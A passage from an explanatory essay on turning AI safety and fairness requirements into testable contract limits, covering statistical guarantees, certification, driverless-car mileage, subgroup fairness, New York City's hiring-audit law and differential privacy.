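Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 university students, predicting grades from nine entrance exams. They required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points. Three standard methods predicted grades that were much too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions stayed within the limit. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with approximate methods such as Student's t-test, which need less data but rely on assumptions that may be slightly wrong. The researchers therefore call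 these versions "quasi-Seldonian".

A second experiment compared algorithms that adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data. Although simulated, the result is good evidence that a penalty differs from a limit, in that a penalised algorithm will allow some harm if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

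### A guarantee on average

Conformal methods provide a different guarantee that needs less data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version closest to an error limit, conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed. It uses a set of calibration cases to adjust one setting of a finished model so that the expected loss on the next case is at most a chosen level.

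A melanoma model might give each photograph a score and flag those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff can only reduce misses, and the method depends on this one-way relationship. The hospital raises the cutoff as far as it can while the misses among its calibration melanomas satisfy

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

As a precaution, the added 1 counts the next patient as a miss. With 59 melanomas the hospital can allow two misses, because 3/60 is exactly 0.05. The smallest usable sample is 19 melanomas with no misses, about a third of the number the zero-failure test needs.

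The saving comes from guaranteeing only the average miss rate. If many hospitals each set a cutoff using their own 59 melanomas and allow two misses, the chance of missing the next melanoma, averaged over all the hospitals, is at most 5%. But if no scores tie, about 43% of the hospitals will have a cutoff whose true miss rate is above 5%. If each hospital instead put its cutoff at the lowest score among its 59 melanomas, fewer than 5% of hospitals would exceed the limit, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure test.

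An average guarantee may suit a vendor that supplies hundreds of hospitals and cares about its total number of misses. It suits a single hospital less well, because that hospital depends on the one cutoff its own calibration happened to produce. A contract that requires a 5% limit "with 95% confidence" needs the stronger kind of guarantee. A conformal guarantee does not meet that requirement, though it can be worded almost identically.

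Both kinds of guarantee assume that the test cases resemble later ones. Conformal risk control needs them to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The original method also needs the one-way relationship between setting and loss, which many measures lack. For example, if a system filters doubtful statements out of its answers to medical questions, a stricter filter can raise or lower the share of the remaining statements that are false. Prinster and colleagues extended the guarantee to such measures, under conditions on how smoothly the loss changes and how much the procedure depends on any one case. They also applied it to AI agents trying out new behaviour, using data from an old policy known to be safe to limit how much more likely a new policy may be to take any given action than the old one.

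### Who sets the limit

Someone must choose the 5% limit, because none of this mathematics determines it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage scheme that separates this choice from the testing. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations over which it must hold. They compare this decision to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. The developer then tests the system by sampling and receives a certificate if an upper bound on the failure rate is within the limit.

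This separation prevents developers from quietly choosing a limit that their system happens to meet, and it shows people who disagree with the limit where to object. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test against the same published numbers without needing to see the model's internals. An updated system has to pass the test again.

For the sampling, Levy and Perl use an existing method called RoMA. It takes one image that the network classifies correctly and generates many random variations of it, such as versions with added glare. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries a mathematical transformation to make them fit. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. An extension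 called gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Their worked example is the camera system that makes a car brake for pedestrians. They take an aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise according to how often each occurs. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real system.

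### One in a billion

Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the size of the test in advance. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the calculation is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure test needs only about 4.6 billion images without an error (ln(100) / 10⁻⁹), which would take under 80 minutes at the same speed.

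It is hard to find 4.6 billion independent images. A developer can make a million variations of one photograph of a pedestrian, but they aren't independent because they all show the same pedestrian on the same street. The Hoeffding margin in gRoMA depends on the number of original photographs. With 10,000 of them, the margin at 99% confidence is about 1.5%, which is 15 million times the limit. The limit is also per hour of driving, while the test measures errors per image, so someone has to decide how many images an hour contains and how many consecutive errors make the car fail to brake.

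Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution is meant to avoid the need for so many tests. If the assumption holds, a few hundred variations are enough to estimate the curve's centre and spread, and the curve then gives the probability of events too rare to appear in the sample. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the average. But a sample of 1,000 rarely contains scores more than three or four standard deviations above the average, so it provides very little evidence that the curve is accurate at six.

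A small error in the estimated spread also has a large effect that far into the tail. If the sample understates the spread by a tenth, the true failure probability is about 33 in a billion instead of 1 in a billion. Or suppose that one variation in a million produces a different effect, such as glare that hides the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 would include such a case only 0.1% of the time. The scores would usually look normal, and the developer would receive a certificate for a system that fails a thousand times as often as the limit allows. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness of this kind, and that an unsafe system could then be certified.

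On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. In a test on language models with typing errors, where the scores were not normally distributed, it was off by at most 0.17 percentage points. That accuracy would be impressive for a limit of 5%, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

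The procedure also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, and measures how often a disturbance makes the network misclassify them. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect conditions could still do well, because the calculation would exclude those pedestrians. The authority would need a separate limit on misses that occur without a disturbance, and the zero-failure test would be enough for that.

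These problems come more from the limit in the braking example than from the two-stage scheme. An authority could set a 5% limit on missed melanomas and have a laboratory test it on 59 or 311 cases, without assuming a bell curve.

### How aviation came by its number

Aircraft engineers have not tried to prove that software meets the one-in-a-billion limit. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft makers apply numerical failure targets to hardware, and that the guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid them. Instead, the guidelines require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the code and test it. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software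 certified under the main standard, DO-178.

This weakens the analogy with aviation. Confidence in aircraft software rests largely on people reading and understanding it, which a performance contract is supposed to make unnecessary.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can measure a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour by running the software. By the zero-failure formula, proving that limit at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 525 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that it would fail only if most versions went wrong at once. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but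 showing that they do would take as much testing as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system and then watches it run without failure for a given time. For that person, the chance that the system will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify reasonable confidence in the next ten hours, but not in the next million. Any stronger claim relies on other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

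### Driving the miles

We can check this reasoning using cars, because failures are rare but fleets are large. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The answer was 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

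The 275 million miles is a minimum, and as with the melanoma model, a good system can easily fail a zero-failure test. Cars with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which 96 people would die. Their 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. The two concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before releasing the cars.

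Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has covered the smaller distance. It had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July and 350 million by early December.

Those miles do not complete the RAND test. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths and serious injuries, so it does not show whether the fleet drove 275 million miles without a fatal crash. The human benchmarks also differ. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on ordinary streets in the same cities, excluding motorways, while the RAND figure covers every road and vehicle in the country. The formula also assumes that the system does not change, but a company that keeps improving its software is adding up miles from different versions.

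The evidence is much stronger for more common events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The benchmark rate is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so a zero-failure test against it takes only about 14 million miles, which the fleet now covers in less than a month. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of crashes in general, which found 1.28 per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

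Kalra and Paddock were right about the arithmetic, and fleets have since grown large enough to do some of the driving it requires. But Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers. It based the decision to release the cars on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Evidence collected in service cannot satisfy a contract that requires proof before the first patient or passenger.

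### Deriving a testable limit from an untestable one

Engineers can sometimes avoid testing for a very low error rate by dividing it among parts of a system. Pai shows how to do this for a camera system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety assessment allows two missed warnings per 10,000 taxi operations.

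The camera takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system gives a warning if the neural network detects the sign in at least six of them. A missed warning therefore requires at least seven misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is

Pr(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. The result equals the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down for safety and requires the network to miss at most 10% of images, at which point the chance of no warning is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A demanding target for the aircraft has become an undemanding one for the network. Using Hoeffding's inequality with a tolerance of 0.012 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, Pai calculates that the test needs 26,393 independent images.

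The 10% threshold follows from a judgement about how bad a missed warning would be. Most performance contracts, including the hospital's with its 5% threshold, leave the choice of value unexplained.

The weak point is the assumption that the network's errors on the 12 images are independent. The images show the same sign within a few seconds, so if fog hides it in one, fog probably hides it in the rest. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all 12 images or none, a network that meets the 10% limit would fail to warn the pilots on 10% of approaches, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai recognises that the images are not independent, and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for verifying them. Engineers therefore also have to test whole approaches with realistic sequences of images. By the zero-failure formula, they need about 15,000 approaches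 without a missed warning to show with 95% confidence that the network meets the permitted rate.

The hospital would face the same choice if it relied on its dermatologists to catch what the model misses. Suppose the model misses 5% of melanomas and a dermatologist who examines every patient separately misses 10%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.5%. Testing the two limits separately takes 59 melanomas for the model and 29 for the dermatologist, with no misses in either test. But both may overlook the same pale, harmless-looking lesions, and then they could together miss as many as 5%. To prove the 0.5% limit without assuming independence, the hospital would have to test the model and dermatologist together on 598 melanomas and find none that both missed.

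## Can a contract protect every group it affects?

The hospital's 5% limit on missed melanomas applies to the average over all its patients. If nine in ten melanomas occur in patients with lighter skin and the model misses 4% of those, it can miss 14% of the melanomas in patients with darker skin and still meet the limit exactly (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%). A hospital that wants to rule this out has to add subgroup targets to the contract, and there are several kinds, which protect patients from different harms.

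### Four kinds of subgroup target

A floor is a minimum level of performance for each group, such as the 5% limit applied to every skin type. Performance can still differ between groups as long as every group is above the floor.

A target of equal error rates requires a model to have the same miss rate and the same false-positive rate (the share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags) in every group. Chouldechova (2017) calls this error rate balance in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If the model meets this target, a healthy patient with dark skin is no more likely to have an unnecessary biopsy than one with light skin.

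Equal selection rates require the model to flag, hire or admit the same share of each group. This requirement protects access to something desirable, and Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and university admissions. It would be a poor fit for the melanoma model, because the disease may be more common in one group. It also doesn't measure whether the model selects the right people. An employer could pick the best tenth of its male applicants and a random tenth of its female applicants and still meet the target.

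US employment regulators have used a looser version called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the employer just meets the rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws on workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule's future in federal practice is uncertain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo that argues that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute.

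Calibration within groups requires a model's risk scores to match the actual rates in every group. Among patients given a 10% chance of melanoma, for example, about 10% in each group should have it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

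### Equality by doing worse

Suppose the model misses 3% of melanomas in light skin and 8% in dark skin. The vendor could equalise the rates by collecting more photographs of dark skin and retraining the model. It could also equalise them at almost no cost by randomly discarding correct flags for patients with light skin until the model misses 8% of their melanomas too. The second method meets the target, but it harms some patients with light skin without helping any other patients.

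Kleinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case. If an illness is equally common in two groups, a model can give everyone the same score, equal to the overall rate of the illness. This model satisfies all three fairness conditions they study, but a doctor cannot use its scores to identify who is ill.

A performance floor for each group prevents this. A 5% limit on the miss rate for each skin type rules out the model that misses 8% in both groups, and it would also rule out the original model until the vendor improved its results on dark skin. A hospital that also cares about the gap could set both a floor for each group and a cap on the difference between them.

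### Why the equality targets conflict

In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that equal reliability made a difference in error rates unavoidable.

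The argument uses the base rate p, which is the share of a group that has the condition, and the precision (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have it. FNR is the miss rate. In a group with base rate p, the model correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of everyone. Precision then fixes how many wrong flags go with these correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people without the condition gives the false-positive rate:

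FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false-positive rates must differ too. Here are two groups of 2,000 people, each with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 30%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 (50%) | 400 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
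| All flagged | 875 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| People without the condition | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The developer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 17.5% and keep its miss rate at 30%, but the model would then wrongly flag 280 people in group B, and only half of the people it flagged in that group would be ill.

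In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff where the high-risk label was equally reliable for both. Chouldechova also showed that if judges give high-risk defendants longer sentences, the average sentence for people who would not reoffend differs between groups by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With the rates in the table and an extra year for a high-risk label, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve about 48 days more on average.

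Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people with the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. Let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of people without it. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the condition, so

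p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, so is the left-hand side, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the division is undefined. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to a neural network, a list of three rules and a panel of judges. A buyer therefore can't avoid the conflict by insisting on an interpretable model. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, and a contract at least puts that choice in writing.

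Floors avoid the conflict because they set limits instead of requiring equality. The hospital could require a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-positive rate of at most 20% for every skin type, whatever the base rates. The chance that a flag is correct would still vary between groups. Suppose melanoma appears in one photograph in 50 for one group and one in 500 for another. If a model were exactly at both limits, about one flag in 11 would be correct in the first group and about one in 106 in the second. A dermatologist who noticed this might start to dismiss flags in the second group, and the contract's limits on the model would not prevent that.

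### The cost of six separate guarantees

Each group with its own target needs its own test data. If the hospital requires the model to pass for all six skin types before buying it, the zero-failure test still needs only 59 melanomas per type, because a model that breaks the limit for any type has at most a 5% chance of passing that type's test.

The hospital needs stricter tests if it plans to use the model for whichever skin types pass. A model slightly above the limit for all six types has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of passing at least one test by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the hospital can divide the 5% equally among the six tests, giving each about 0.83%. Each test then needs 94 melanomas with no misses, or 564 in all.

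Few good models would pass for all six skin types. A model that misses only 1% of melanomas in every group has about a 39% chance of passing for any one skin type and a 0.3% chance of passing for all six. Allowing some misses would let more good models pass, but would require even larger samples. How long testing takes depends on the groups with the fewest cases. If one photograph in 500 shows a melanoma, collecting 94 cases for one skin type takes about 47,000 photographs from patients with that skin type.

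### Groups within groups

Six skin types, two sexes and four age bands make 48 combinations. With the 5% divided among 48 tests, each test needs 134 melanomas, or 6,432 in all. Testing the attributes one at a time would require far fewer melanomas, but it can leave serious failures undetected. Suppose a test includes 100 melanomas from each of four groups: younger men, older men, younger women and older women. The model misses ten in younger men, ten in older women and none in the others. Its miss rate is 5% for men, women, younger patients and older patients, but 10% for younger men and older women.

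Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though the problem can arise unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often met their targets for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

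The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. If a record has ten yes-or-no attributes, and a group can require, exclude or ignore each one, there are 59,048 groups besides the whole population. Kearns and colleagues studied how an auditor could find, among so many groups, the one that a model treats most differently from everyone else. Their measure multiplies the difference by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can differ by at most 2 percentage points, but one that makes up 2% can differ by up to 50.

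Because of this weighting, auditing many groups takes less data than one might expect. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 people are enough to estimate the share of the population that both belongs to a given group and gets a flag, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Estimating that share for all 59,048 groups at once takes about 73,000 people, only four times as many. However, the audit protects small groups only weakly, because an error of one percentage point of the whole population is large relative to a small group. An audit of misses would also have to count only people with confirmed melanomas.

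Searching for badly treated groups is harder. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance whenever a good enough rule exists. For example, if the rule "older and female" helps to predict whom the model flags, the model must be flagging older women at an unusual rate. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, although ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. An auditor who finds no badly treated group has therefore not proved that none exists, although one who does find such a group can prove it with a fresh sample.

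They also proposed training fair models through a game between two programs. A learner chooses an accurate model, an auditor finds the group it treats worst, and the learner adjusts. If both programs solve their part in each round, the game converges on the most accurate solution that satisfies the target for every group in the class. That solution may be a random mixture of models, so whether the hospital flags a particular photograph could depend on which model the software draws.

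Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extended calibration to many overlapping groups at once, which they call multicalibration. Their method repeatedly corrects a model:

1. It looks for a group and a score at which the model is wrong on average. For example, 18% of the older women with a score of 10% might have melanoma.
2. It moves those people's scores to the observed rate, here 18%.
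3. It repeats the search until no large enough error remains.

The process must end, because each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores. If every correction affects at least 1% of patients and changes their scores by at least five percentage points, the error falls by at least 0.01 × 0.05² each time, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any collection of large groups, a multicalibrated model exists that is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

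Unlike some ways of equalising error rates, these corrections don't make the model worse for the group it already serves well. But they require confirmed outcomes for enough people in each group at each score, including patients who wouldn't normally have a biopsy. A program can check a short list of groups one by one, but a very large class of groups poses the same search problem that Kearns and colleagues' auditor faces. Multicalibration also can't provide equal error rates where base rates differ, and it doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, so the hospital would still need its 5% floor.

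### Groups that nobody labelled

All these methods need someone to record the attributes that define a group. Sometimes the patients a model fails share no recorded attribute. Suppose one melanoma in 20 has almost no pigment, and the model misses half of these but only 2.6% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of just under 5%. If these low-pigment melanomas were equally common in every skin type, sex and age band, the model could meet a 5% limit for each of those groups too.

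A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and less solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges, and a model may recognise some of these much better than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. These subsets can matter more than their size suggests, since a rare form of a disease may also be the most dangerous.

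They describe three ways to look for such groups. In schema completion, experts list the important subtypes in advance and label the test cases accordingly. In error auditing, someone looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar images into clusters and compares the model's performance across them. Schema completion can find only the subtypes experts think of, but its results fit easily into a contract because each subtype can have its own limit. The hospital could ask pathologists to record whether each melanoma had pigment and set a separate limit on the miss rate for those without it.

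Automatic searches can miss failing groups, a problem researchers have not fully solved. The searches often cluster images by a model's internal representation, but training encourages a network to ignore details that don't affect its answer, such as small differences between scanners. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the representation may therefore lack the information that would reveal the failing group. Methods for training models to do well on their worst group don't remove the difficulty either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these methods typically assume that developers know or can approximate the groups, while the failures that matter to doctors may not match the information that hospitals keep.

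### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is a large practical test of subgroup measurement. Since July 2023, it has prohibited employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

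The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor makes the same comparison using the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must do these calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

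One of the rule's worked examples shows why combinations of sex and race matter. A tool screens 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. The impact ratio for women is 0.979, and the lowest for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. But the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, because the tool selects seven of 17. If it selected one more, the ratio would be about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could omit this one, the only ratio below 0.8 in the example.

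Local Law 144 requires two parts of a performance contract, the measures and the conditions for applying them, but has no rule for pass or fail. In the rule's second example, the scoring rate for Asian women is a third of the rate for Hispanic men, and the employer can keep using the tool. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the department's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's results. Publicity was meant to push employers towards fairer tools.

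For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers could use the same software and reasonably reach different conclusions. Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

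The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, and the reports omitted a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

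Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it appears to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

They considered missing data a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If x applicants are unknown, all of them might belong to a particular group, and the tool might have selected all of them or none. The group's true selection rate could then be anywhere in the range

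selected / (applicants + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The rule's first example includes 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Depending on how many of them were Native American women and how many of those were selected, the selection rate for that group could be anywhere from about 3% (7/267) to about 96% (257/267). In the published audits that gave enough information for this calculation, up to 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones.

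Some audits provided little evidence about real hiring. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also pool their data, so an audit on a company's website may include little data on that company's own applicants. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can also mislead if an employer interviews only the top 5%, since groups with equal shares above the median can have very different shares in the top 5%.

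Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

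Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the line told one caller to complain to the employer. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that hadn't published one.

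*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Closer enforcement could make more audits public. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied with it, and anyone who wants the tool changed has to rely on other discrimination laws.

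## Which ethical requirements can be written as measurable obligations?

A New York employer can publish excellent impact ratios without ever telling a rejected applicant why the software screened her out. Selection rates are easy to put in a contract, but reasons are not. In general, an ethical requirement suits a performance contract if it meets four conditions:

1. It concerns what a system does, or what happens to people as a result, rather than what anyone intended.
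2. Someone can measure it with data they can realistically get.
3. There is a good reason for putting the threshold at one value and not another.
4. A good average is good enough. This fails if treating most people well does nothing to excuse treating one person badly.

Limits on harm rates do well on all four conditions. The melanoma model's output shows whether it flagged a lesion, and histology shows whether the lesion was a melanoma. The hospital can justify a threshold by comparing it with its own dermatologists' miss rate. No screening service finds every melanoma, so it is reasonable to judge the model by its miss rate, provided that a minimum detection rate for each group stops the misses from falling mainly on one group. Most other ethical requirements have trouble meeting at least one of the conditions.

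### Privacy

Suppose the vendor wants to retrain its model on the hospital's photographs. Patients may worry that someone could later work out from the model whether their own photograph was in the training data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, puts an exact limit on this risk. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

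Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including one patient's photograph can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

An old survey technique uses randomness to protect respondents. A researcher asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully; if it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say "yes" three-quarters of the time, and everyone else says it a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer reveals much, but the researcher can still estimate how many people in the sample would truthfully answer "yes".

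The guarantee is hard to confirm from results. A "yes" looks the same whether or not the person tossed a coin, and a finished model looks much the same whether or not its training was private. An auditor who can rerun the training could produce many models, half with a certain patient's record and half without, and try to tell them apart. If ε is 1, the auditor can't guess correctly more than 73% of the time on average (e/(1 + e)), whatever the method. An auditor who reliably guesses correctly 90% of the time has shown that ε is at least 2.2. But an auditor who does no better than chance has not shown that ε is small, because a better method might succeed, or the same method might succeed with another patient's record. Proving the guarantee requires a mathematical analysis of the procedure and a check that the vendor's code follows it.

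The tasks in Shen's contracts all involve running a finished model, but differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the model. A laboratory could not verify the guarantee by running the model, however many times it did so. It would need access to the training code, but it would not need to understand how the model recognises melanoma.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for each person separately, so averaging is not a problem here. The threshold is harder to justify. An ε of 1 lets one record make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and an ε of 8 nearly 3,000 times, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much is acceptable. The definition also covers only what people can learn from someone's participation. A model trained on other people's photographs may still expose a patient if it can infer a disease from her face.

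### Fairness to individuals

Group targets compare rates, but people also think of fairness as something owed to each person. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the treatment person x receives, D measures how far apart two treatments are, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. If a lender and its regulator agree that two loan applicants differ by 0.05, the applicants' chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. A tester could check all 50 million pairs among 10,000 applicants without looking inside the model.

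Agreeing on d is difficult. Two applicants might have the same income, but one spent three years out of work caring for a child. People disagree about whether that gap should count against her, so choosing any value of d for this pair means taking a side. The definition also rules out ordinary cutoffs. If a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, applicants with scores of 599 and 600 are almost identical but get opposite results. To comply, the lender would have to approve people near the cutoff at random, with a probability that rises gradually with the score.

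Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if she had belonged to a different group. For someone in group a with known characteristics x,

Pr(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = Pr(Ŷ_b = y | x, a)

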